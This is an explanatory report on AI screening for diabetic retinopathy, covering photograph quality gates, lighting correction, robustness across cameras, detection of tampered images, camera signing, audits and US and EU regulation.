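Eye drops that widen the pupil make more photographs gradable. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), two doctors photographed 700 people with diabetes, using a hand-held camera before and after the drops. The share of patients with at least one eye that one of the doctors could not grade fell from 31.0% without drops to 11.4% with them. The share with two ungradable eyes fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. But drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for hours, so many programmes first try to take photographs without them. In the Indian programme that uses Google's grading system, staff take up to three photographs of an eye and give drops only if all three fail.

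The photographer matters too. In a Temple University comparison reported by MDedge in 2024, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from eye clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the eye clinics had a trained ophthalmic photographer.

Image quality varies even more between cameras. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, compared 19,408 photographs from Thailand's national programme. The proportion that could not be graded ranged from 5.8% to 42.9% across cameras. More megapixels did not guarantee a gradable photograph, as 21.8% were ungradable with an 18-megapixel camera and 15.4% with a 10-megapixel one. However, each camera was used on different patients, and people with ungradable photographs were eight years older on average, so the cameras may not explain all of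 the difference.

### How a quality gate decides

A quality gate is often a second network, trained on photographs that people have labelled gradable or ungradable. It scores each photograph, and the software does not grade those that score below a set threshold. Raising the threshold excludes more bad photographs but also more usable ones.

Studies differ on what makes a photograph gradable. In the Thai data, specialists called a photograph ungradable if they could not see the retina clearly out to one disc width from the centre of vision. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* required at least 80% of the picture to be visible, with the vessels clear up to their third branching. *The German National Cohort* (2026) compared four networks trained on such labels with five experts on 100 photographs, and the networks' correlation with the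 experts' average score ranged from 0.54 to 0.89.

Two recent studies allow a direct comparison between commercial gates and human graders. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had American ophthalmologists regrade 4,537 photographs that Google's system had screened. In *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) ran two systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on the same 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, where staff did not widen the pupils. The table also includes the Indian public clinic and the Danish general practices studied by Krogh and colleagues.

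| Setting and software | Refused or flagged by software | Ungradable to people | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Google's system | 20.9% | 13.1% | Photographs |
| Germany, IDx-DR | 25.5% | About 23% | Patients |
| Germany, RetCAD | 7.0% | About 23% | Patients |
| India, public clinic | 0.6% | 7.3% | Eyes |
| Denmark, RetinaLyze | 0% | 18.6% | Photographs |

Google's quality gate rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade. Its developers had set the threshold high to give the grading network better pictures. RetCAD was much more lenient. It scores quality from 0 to 100 and flags photographs below 25, but photographs that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable scored 32 on average, so many of them would pass. In the Indian public clinic, the gate caught only four of the 50 eyes that people found ungradable.

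When software and clinic staff disagree about whether a photograph is gradable, the software may be right. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), specialists reviewed a sample of Thai photographs on which the software and a local grader had disagreed, and sided with the software 70.9% of the time. But a gradability check that works with one camera may fail with another. In Srinivasan and colleagues' comparison, the share of ungradable photographs that the software recognised ranged from 39.6% to 96.4%, depending on the camera.

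### What a rejection costs

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses grew frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures.

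The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Those patients no longer received an instant result, but the review avoided some unnecessary trips.

Gates can cause more referrals than the disease does. In the Indian sample, Google's system refused 947 photographs and graded 674 as moderate retinopathy or worse. The programme referred patients in both groups, which protected some people with serious disease. The published percentages imply that the gate refused about a dozen of the 146 photographs with severe or proliferative retinopathy. The grading network rated four others too low, as moderate, but all 146 still led to a referral. The gate refused photographs from older people more often, at 32.5% for those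 over 60 compared with 14.9% for younger people.

The German results depend heavily on what a clinic does when IDx-DR gives no result. Of the 313 patients with referable disease, IDx-DR flagged 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130, because their photographs were poor, incomplete or missing. Its sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result. That falls to 52.7% if everyone without a result counts as missed, and rises to 94.2% if the clinic refers them all. As with the EyeQ photographs, the problem was more common among people with disease. IDx-DR gave no result for 42% of patients with referable disease, compared with 31% of the others.

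Referring everyone with flagged photographs has a drawback too, because it would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist. RetCAD gives a severity score even for photographs it flags, so those scores can be used instead. With the maker's threshold, it missed 80 patients with referable disease, 13 of them severe. Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the threshold, which cut the misses to 15, two of them severe, with 766 referrals in total. That looks slightly better than refusing a quarter of the patients. However, they chose and tested the threshold on the same patients, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

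A referral also helps only if the patient goes. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested a phone-based camera at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Its gate checked each picture immediately, and the operator could try twice more. Even so, 11.7% of the 1,357 people in the analysis had no gradable eye, as did 35% of the 80 who already knew they had diabetes. The analysis excluded another 232 people whose eye conditions, mostly dense cataracts, had prevented a usable photograph. Including them raises the overall figure to about 25%. Staff referred 739 people because of poor photographs or other findings, and only 218 (29.5%) attended.

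### Correcting the lighting

Some software evens out the lighting before grading. The usual methods compare each pixel with the average brightness of its neighbourhood, M. If I is the pixel's value, the software can calculate

divided value = I / M

subtracted value = I − M

Suppose a dark lesion has a value of 0.30 on a background of 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lesion is small, M is close to the background value. In the table, the ratio is lesion divided by background, and the difference is background minus lesion.

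| Light | Lesion | Background | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 1.65 times as bright | 0.495 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 3 times as bright | 0.90 | 1.00 (cut off from 1.20) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Normal plus 0.20 of stray light | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Division undoes any smooth brightening or darkening that stays within the camera's range. Subtraction does not, because the difference between the lesion and its background grows and shrinks with the light. Subtraction does remove stray light that adds the same amount everywhere, as haze might, whereas division leaves the lesion too faint. Neither method recovers brightness values that the camera has cut off. At three times the light, this cutoff happens to bring the difference back to 0.10, so subtraction gives the normal answer by coincidence, while division makes the lesion look much fainter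 than it is.

The best-known version of subtraction comes from B. Graham, who won the 2015 Kaggle contest. With pixel values from 0 to 255, it calculates

new value = 4 × (I − M) + 128

Healthy retina then becomes a uniform grey of 128. The lesion in the example, which is 25.5 steps darker than its background, becomes 26. In a photograph with half the light, the same lesion becomes 77, which is much paler. With 1.65 times the light it would be −40, which the software has to store as 0.

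Both methods also weaken large lesions, because the lesion itself lowers the local average M. Graham's method uses a Gaussian-weighted average with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, or about a quarter of a millimetre of retina in a photograph 512 pixels wide. A round haemorrhage one millimetre across would keep only about a tenth of its contrast at the centre, though its edge would still stand out.

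Histogram equalisation uses the order of the pixel values. The software divides the photograph into tiles and replaces each pixel with the share of pixels in its tile that are no brighter. Suppose a tile has 1,000 pixels, with 20 in a dark lesion at 0.30 and the rest spread evenly between 0.38 and 0.42. The lesion's new value is 0.02. Multiplying all the original values by 1.65 or adding 0.20 doesn't change their order, so the lesion still gets 0.02. At three times the light, the lesion is still the darkest thing in the tile, but a bright exudate would merge with the background because both would reach the maximum pixel value.

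This correction also amplifies noise. Two pixels of healthy retina at 0.39 and 0.41 would end up at about 0.27 and 0.76, so a trivial difference would grow to about half the brightness range. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) reduces this by capping how many pixels count towards any narrow band of brightness. The cap makes the correction slightly less exact, because brightening spreads the same pixels over more bands.

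Huang and colleagues tested Graham's method and CLAHE with their ResNet-50 on EyePACS. Both methods made lesions easier for a person to see, but kappa fell by about 0.5% with Graham's method and 0.7% with CLAHE. They suggest the corrections introduced noise and artefacts. They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar lighting, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection and had the same mixture of exposures. The network had therefore already learned to handle most of the exposures in the test. A correction might be more useful with a new camera. Neither of the two methods tested was division by the local mean, which best suits an ordinary exposure fault.

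### Restoring lost detail

A restoration network takes a poor photograph and returns a clearer one. Developers can train it to reproduce good photographs from artificially damaged copies. *Modeling and Enhancing Low-quality Retinal Fundus Images* introduced cofe-Net, which was designed to correct a photograph while preserving its lesions. It helped software trace vessels and outline the optic disc. *Degradation-invariant Enhancement of Fundus Images via Pyramid Constraint Network* (2022) reports that a later design, PCE-Net, did better than earlier methods at enhancement and at tracing structures. PCE-Net learned only from artificial damage but also improved real clinical photographs. General-purpose programs for turning one kind of picture into another did less well on retinal structures.

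Neither result shows that grading improves. A network can fill in vessels and the optic disc from its training because they appear in every eye in a fairly predictable layout, but microaneurysms can appear almost anywhere, and most eyes have none. In 2023, Huang and colleagues still listed quality enhancement only as something that might help grading.

A simple calculation suggests how restoration could erase a lesion. Suppose a patch is so dark that nobody can tell whether it contains a microaneurysm, and one in ten such patches did contain one in training. The pixel's original value was 80 with a microaneurysm and 120 without. A network trained to minimise the average squared error does best by returning the average:

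0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 120 = 116

The microaneurysm has almost disappeared from the restored photograph, even when the eye had one. If the developer also trains the network to produce realistic pictures, it may output 80 or 120 instead of a blurry value in between. It would then sometimes add a lesion that wasn't there and sometimes remove a real one, and a person looking at the restored photograph couldn't tell.

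To find out how often this happens, researchers could take a poor and a good photograph of the same eye on the same day. They could restore the poor one, have experts mark the lesions in both, and compare the grades. Artificial damage is less suitable because the network may have learned to reverse that particular kind of damage.

### Training for different lighting and cameras

The easiest way to prepare a network for bad lighting is to vary the training photographs at random. Huang and colleagues changed brightness, contrast and colour saturation by up to 20% each time the network received a photograph. Together with random cropping, this raised kappa by 0.43%. Adding a second kind of colour change made grading worse, perhaps because the photographs became too unlike real ones. A 20% change lowers a pixel value of 120 to no less than 96, whereas halving the light lowers it to 60, so this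 training doesn't prepare a network for photographs that dark.

Changing the colours can even make grading less accurate with a new camera. *AdvBlur* (Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025) gives results for networks trained on EyePACS photographs from three types of camera, A, B and C, and tested on two others, D and E. Most of the figures come from the 2024 study that introduced RADR, one of the methods in the table.

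| Training on cameras A, B and C | Camera D | Camera E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 82.5% | 75.2% |
| Random colour changes | 59.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 79.7% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| RADR | 79.1% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| AdvBlur | 81.8% | 83.3% | 82.6% |

RADR tries to make the network forget which camera took the photograph. A second part of the network guesses the camera from the patterns that the first part has extracted, and training rewards the first part for making that guess fail. In general form, the first part minimises

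grading loss − λ × camera-guessing loss

where λ sets how much hiding the camera counts. The method is called domain-adversarial training, but the contest is between two parts of the same network and involves no attack on the photograph. It needs to know which camera took each training photograph, and RADR also used the EyeQ quality labels.

DRGen, from 2022, averages the network's weights from several points in training and adds a penalty intended to make the training gradients vary less. Its developers trained on three collections at a time, tested on the fourth, and reported an average accuracy of 69.1% on Messidor-1, Messidor-2 and APTOS. Kanagalingam and colleagues report that another team repeated the procedure and got only 58.5%, so the original figure may depend on training details that are hard to reproduce.

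The most direct remedy is to train on photographs like those the system will grade. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested a commercial system, developed on hospital photographs taken through dilated pupils, on photographs that field workers in India had taken with a hand-held camera and without dilating drops. Across 20,489 eyes, the system identified 62.7% of those with referable disease and either called the rest non-referable or refused to grade them. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) trained a new network on hand-held photographs from a similar programme and reported a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%. The tests differ, and the second used photographs from the same collection as the training set, which makes its figures look better. Still, the gap between 62.7% and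 93.9% is far larger than any in the table of training methods.

### AdvBlur

Kanagalingam and colleagues tried to stop the network from using the photograph's background. This is a sensible target because Li and colleagues had found that RETFound's accuracy fell when they changed the background's brightness and colour.

AdvBlur adds a heavily blurred copy of each training photograph. A median filter replaces every pixel with the middle value of the 151-by-151 square around it, which contains 22,801 pixels. This wipes out vessels and lesions but keeps the broad colour and shading. For an ordinary photograph, the network learns the correct grade with the usual cross-entropy loss. For a blurred one, it learns to give all five grades the same probability, 0.2, and the loss is

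(1/5) × Σ (pₖ − 0.2)²

If the network gives grade 0 a probability of 0.6 and each of the other four grades 0.1, this loss is 0.04. It is zero only when all five grades get the same probability. The aim is to stop the network from predicting a grade from shading and colour alone.

AdvBlur's training does not require the network to give the same grade under different backgrounds. The network could therefore learn to give equal probabilities when it detects that the vessels are missing, while still letting the background affect its grade whenever they are present. A photograph with its sharp detail intact and its lighting changed would test this, but AdvBlur did not include one.

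AdvBlur had the highest average accuracy on the two unseen cameras, at 82.6%, but it led by only 1.2 percentage points, and RADR did slightly better on camera E. On camera D, the accuracy of RADR and AugMix varied by about five points between training runs, while AdvBlur's varied by 0.3, so AdvBlur's more consistent advantage may be stability. For comparison, always returning grade 0 would score about 73.5% on the usual EyePACS mix of grades.

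Kanagalingam and colleagues also trained AdvBlur on EyePACS and tested it on three outside collections. It correctly graded 62.9% of photographs in Messidor-1, 74.9% in Messidor-2 and 68.3% in APTOS. Its average was 68.7%, compared with 65.7% for RADR and 60.4% for a version of DRGen trained on the same photographs. AdvBlur's advantage over DRGen shrank or disappeared with smaller training sets. It led by 1.6 points after training on Messidor-1 but trailed by more than three points after training on Messidor-2 or APTOS.

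The AdvBlur researchers tested the effect of low-quality photographs by removing those labelled "Reject" from the training data. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.6% to 68.5% on the outside collections and from 82.6% to 83.0% on the unseen cameras. They concluded that poor photographs do not much affect AdvBlur. The result suggests only that poor photographs do little harm in training, because the test didn't measure how accurately the trained network grades them.

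Other versions of the method were less accurate. With ordinary cross-entropy and the blurred photographs as a sixth class, accuracy was 80.2% on the unseen cameras and 65.5% on the outside collections. With three other kinds of blur in place of the median filter, it was 77% to 78% on the unseen cameras and about 57% on the outside collections. It is odd that the choice of blur matters so much, and an independent replication would help show whether the median filter really works better.

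### Would these remedies stop a computed exposure?

Despite its name, AdvBlur uses no adversarial examples. Its median filter is the same for every photograph and does not depend on the network, unlike the perturbations in adversarial training. Kanagalingam and colleagues did not attack the finished network, nor did Huang and colleagues attack theirs when comparing lighting corrections. The clinic studies of quality gates used unaltered photographs, and the gains from cofe-Net and PCE-Net were in image enhancement and tracing. None of this work shows whether a remedy would withstand an exposure computed to change the grade.

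In the earlier example of Cheng and colleagues' blending attack, two simple lighting corrections remove the overall brightening but leave the microaneurysm fainter than it should be. The attack changed a row of pixels from 120, 120, 80 and 120 to 131, 131, 101 and 121, where the third pixel is the microaneurysm. Dividing by the row's average puts the microaneurysm at 0.73 before the attack and 0.83 after it, and subtracting the average puts it at −30 before and −20 after. Both corrections would probably work better against a computed map that a real lamp could produce, because such a map changes the detail and the brightness together.

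A fair test would need an adaptive attack. If C is the lighting correction or restoration, q the gate's score and t its threshold, the attacker looks for

the E that maximises J(φ(C(X ⊙ E)), y), with q(X ⊙ E) ≥ t

in addition to the usual limit on E. The attacker can calculate gradients through division, subtraction or a restoration network as easily as through the grading network itself. CLAHE is harder to attack this way because it counts pixels in bands of brightness. Like the local binary patterns in the feature-fusion defence, it has a gradient that is zero or misleading in many places, so testers would need a smooth approximation or a search without gradients.

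## Can a tampered photograph be caught before it is graded?

A clinic could still use a network that is easy to fool if the clinic could detect altered photographs and send them to a person. One way is to examine how the network responds to each photograph. In the main test on fundus photographs, this separated perturbed photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, but the attackers did not try to evade the detector. Another way is to check that the file has not changed since the camera produced it. This catches any later change, however faint, but not a change made in front of the lens.

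### How the network's inner features give a perturbation away

Each layer of a network turns the photograph into a new set of numbers, called features. In the ResNet-50 that Ma and colleagues attacked, the second-to-last layer produces 128 features, so each photograph is a point in a 128-dimensional space. Photographs that get the same answer tend to lie close together. A perturbation hardly changes the pixels, but it has to move the point a long way to change the answer, and the point may land where few ordinary photographs lie.

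Kernel density measures how crowded that place is:

KD(x) = (1/N) × Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here f(x) is the list of features for the new photograph, and the xᵢ are the N training photographs in the class the network assigned to it. The bars stand for distance, and σ sets how quickly a training photograph's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1 and three training photographs, the density is 0.50 if they lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1, but 0.00008 if they lie at distances of 3, 3 and 4.

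Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how the distances to the nearest neighbours compare with one another:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/n) × Σ log(rᵢ / rₙ)]

where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and rₙ the distance to the furthest of the n neighbours considered. With neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The second pattern is typical of a point some way outside a cluster, because all the members of the cluster are about equally far from it.

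Kernel density gives one score per photograph, while LID gives one for each layer. In both cases, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) then estimates how likely the photograph is to carry a perturbation.

### Results on fundus photographs

Ma and colleagues attacked the photographs that their referral network had classified correctly. They trained the detectors on photographs from one set of 8,515 and tested them on another set of 2,129. They also trained two detectors directly on the 128 features. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, and the other used coarsely rounded features. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a detector scores a perturbed photograph higher than a clean one. BIM is a close variant of PGD, and CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

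| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LID | 94.2% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Features, random forest | 99.97% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Rounded features | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Kernel density did almost as well on chest X-rays and skin photographs, with an AUC above 99% throughout. LID was less reliable, and its AUC against FGSM fell to 78.4% on X-rays and 64.8% on skin photographs. According to earlier studies that Ma and colleagues cite, such detectors often score below 80% against FGSM and BIM on everyday photographs.

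Ma and colleagues think perturbations are easier to detect in medical images because the patterns inside the network are simpler, so a distortion stands out. They also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the network's answer. In the medical examples, the attack shifted the most influential area from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, whereas in a photograph of a cat it shifted only from the ear to the face. The maps cover only a few images, a limitation shared by their explanation of why medical networks are vulnerable.

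A random forest trained only on FGSM or only on PGD photographs also detected each of the other three attacks with an AUC of 100%. However, Ma and colleagues made the test easier by training and testing on the same photographs and changing only the attack. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples, so it was unlikely to raise false alarms on clean photographs it had already seen. They did not repeat the test with kernel density or LID.

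All four attacks add noise and were designed to fool the grading network without regard to the detector. Later attacks that took the detector into account lowered detection rates.

Researchers are still developing the idea. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists LID among the existing methods and tests a new feature-based detector on everyday photographs. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for radiology images that needs no training. The software slightly disturbs each image and compares the network's predictions before and after. Its developers report unusually high detection rates and claim that nobody can adapt an attack to evade it, but failing to find such an attack is weak evidence that none exists. The method would also need testing on eyes near the boundary between two grades,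 because a small disturbance could change the grade of a photograph that nobody had tampered with.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong nearly every time

Suppose someone has altered one photograph in 100,000. A detector that catches it but also flags 1% of clean photographs will raise about 1,000 false alarms for that one real case:

0.01 × 99,999 ≈ 1,000

A flagged photograph then has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being altered.

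A detector with an AUC of 100% in testing could still produce far more false alarms than there are real cases. About 91% of the 2,129 test photographs were correctly classified, which gives about 1,940 clean ones. Even if none of these sets off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.15% (at 95% confidence). If one photograph in 100,000 is tampered with, that rate would mean 150 false alarms per real case. To be reasonably sure that false alarms do not outnumber real cases, a tester would need about 300,000 clean photographs without a single false alarm, more than three times the 88,702 in the whole EyePACS collection.

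LID, which reached 94.2% against FGSM, also looks worse at a strict threshold. If the scores of clean and perturbed photographs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the clean photographs would catch only 46% of the perturbed ones.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of unaltered photographs, staff must reread about 1,000 in every 100,000. That is not much work, and an image-quality check can easily reject far more. But staff who have never seen a real case may stop taking the alarms seriously. Detectors are better suited to attacks on many patients at once. If an attacker alters 100 of a clinic's next 1,000 photographs, the same detector raises about 100 real alarms and nine false ones, and staff who normally see ten alarms would notice the increase.

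### Would a detector mistake bad exposure for tampering?

Bad exposure can also produce unusual features, so a detector might flag a poor photograph that nobody has tampered with. Ma and colleagues did not test this separately, but their results are mildly reassuring. Their photographs came from EyePACS, and the EyeQ experts put 19% of the EyePACS photographs they examined in the "Reject" group. If the test photographs had the same mix, about 370 of the clean ones were that poor, and kernel density still ranked every perturbed photograph as more suspicious than any of them.

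However, the grading network had trained on the same mix of exposures. A new camera or a misaligned lamp could put many photographs in sparse parts of the feature space at once, which might look like a mass attack. Researchers could first sort a detector's false alarms by EyeQ label, then repeat the test on photographs from a camera that wasn't used to train either the network or the detector.

It is unclear whether these detectors would catch a smooth, computed change of exposure. None of Ma and colleagues' four attacks changes exposure, and Cheng and colleagues did not run a detector on their altered photographs. Kernel density might still work, since it depends on the network's response and not on visible grain. But a smooth change could leave the features closer to those of ordinary dark or bright photographs, making it harder to distinguish from an accidental fault.

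The distinction often matters little for the patient, because the sensible response to either is to take another photograph. If the second photograph looks normal on the camera's own screen but triggers the detector again, the fault is probably in the software between the camera and the network.

### Signing the photograph in the camera

A more direct method is to check whether the file has changed since the camera saved it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one pixel by one brightness step changes about half of those bits, so a hash detects the faintest perturbation as easily as a black square.

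The camera has to sign a hash of the photograph with a secret key, because anyone who can alter the file can also replace an unsigned hash. The grading software recalculates the hash, checks it against the signature with the matching public key, and refuses the photograph if the check fails. Unlike a feature-based detector, this check doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the perturbation.

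The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, advises device makers in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) to verify the integrity of all incoming data and confirm that it comes from a trusted source. The FDA warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, codes that reveal accidental transmission errors, because they don't protect against deliberate changes. It also recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits, but a perturbed photograph would pass that check because its pixel values are still between 0 and 255.

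Several details affect how well signing works in a clinic:

- Software that compresses or resizes a photograph also changes its hash. The grader has to check the original file before cropping and shrinking it, or each program along the way has to sign its own output.
- An old photograph of a healthy eye keeps its valid signature. To stop someone from submitting it again for another visit, the camera should sign the patient's number and the time together with the image.
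- If all cameras shared one key, a thief who extracted it from one could forge photographs from any of them. The FDA advises makers to design systems so that breaking into one device does not reveal the keys of others.

A signature shows only that a file has not changed since the camera signed it. If someone sticks a patch on the lens, as Finlayson and colleagues suggested, or tampers with the lamp, the camera will sign the altered picture as genuine. It will do the same if malicious software changes the image inside the camera before signing. Signing also doesn't protect against an intruder who alters the pixel values after the grading software has checked the file, or who changes the grade in the record.

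### Earlier photographs, second readers and audits

Comparing a new photograph with earlier ones of the same eye can expose a substituted photograph, but it is much less useful for finding a perturbation. If the new photograph is 20% brighter, a pixel that was 120 changes by 24 steps, and this harmless difference would hide a perturbation of one or two steps. Comparing the file with an untouched copy kept on the camera would work far better, since any difference would be suspicious.

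Software could also compare an eye's grades across visits. An eye that goes from severe retinopathy to none in a year, without treatment, deserves a second look. But this check cannot help on a first visit, and it misses an attack that hides disease that developed since the last visit, because the eye is graded healthy both times.

A second human reader can catch some tampering that signing misses. Ma and colleagues point out that the stickers and patches used to fool networks in the physical world are obvious to people. But a reader can help only if they see the photograph. If software took over the first reading in England and people still reread the photographs of only 10% of the patients it cleared, a patient whose disease an attacker had hidden would have a one in ten chance of being checked by a person.

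Random rereading works better as an audit. The programme described earlier screens 10,000 people a year and, at 87% sensitivity, misses 130 with referable disease. Rereading the photographs of a random tenth of cleared patients would find about 13 of these missed cases a year, or 40 if an attack lowered sensitivity to 60%, assuming the human readers miss nothing. After one month, the readers would have found about three cases instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. After three months, they would have found about ten instead of three, and chance alone would produce ten or more only about one time in 500.

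Severe missed cases can also be a sign of tampering. Without an attack, the eight systems that Rudnicka and colleagues tested rarely missed patients who needed urgent referral, so even two or three eyes with proliferative retinopathy among the reread photographs would justify an investigation.

Counting referrals requires no extra reading but gives a weaker signal. In the same example, the number of flagged patients falls from about 148 a month to 125, while chance alone typically moves it by about 11. A clinic could also send photographs with known grades through the whole system every week. This would reveal a universal perturbation added to every image, but not an attack limited to selected patients' photographs.

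| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based detector | Noise from known attacks | Attacks designed around it; smooth exposure changes are untested |
| Signature made in the camera | Any later change to the file | Changes in front of the lens or inside the camera; use of a stolen key |
| Earlier photographs | Another person's eye; a sudden drop in grade | First visits; new disease |
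| Second reader | Visible patches; lesions the network missed | Lesions too dark to see; photographs nobody rereads |
| Audit of grades | Attacks on many patients | An attack on one patient |

When any of these checks raises an alarm, someone has to find out what happened. The FDA recommends that devices record suspected intrusions and store the logs off the device so that investigators can examine them later.

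### What American and European regulators require

The FDA's guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and covers any medical device that contains software, whether or not it connects to a network. It makes recommendations, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for dealing with security weaknesses, follow processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components they use.

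The recommendations still influence the FDA's decision when a maker applies to sell a device. The FDA gives the example of a nursing-station alarm that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. The agency may ask for more data and, if the answer is inadequate, would probably find the device not equivalent to the one already on the market. That finding would block the usual route to sale.

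The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses adversarial examples. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their makers to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, which should cover a badly exposed photograph. Paragraph 5 covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties" and calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The Act therefore treats what researchers call adversarial robustness mostly as a matter of cybersecurity.

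Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack. It also might not cover a clinic that alters its own photographs to earn more from follow-up care, because the clinic might not count as an unauthorised third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the legal terms with machine learning research to help those writing the technical standards. It argues that the robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions to performance.

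Article 15 does not yet apply to grading software. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. Grading software should usually meet both conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules for such products to 2 August 2028. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay, because the dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready.

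Many systems will be exempt from the new rules at first, even after August 2028. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling the model without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could include those used in public screening programmes.

The requirements may also shrink. The July regulation allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where medical device law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and asked for rules tailored to medical AI. This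 is the committee's negotiating position and is not yet law.

Makers also lack most of the technical standards that describe how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, and the others were still in development.
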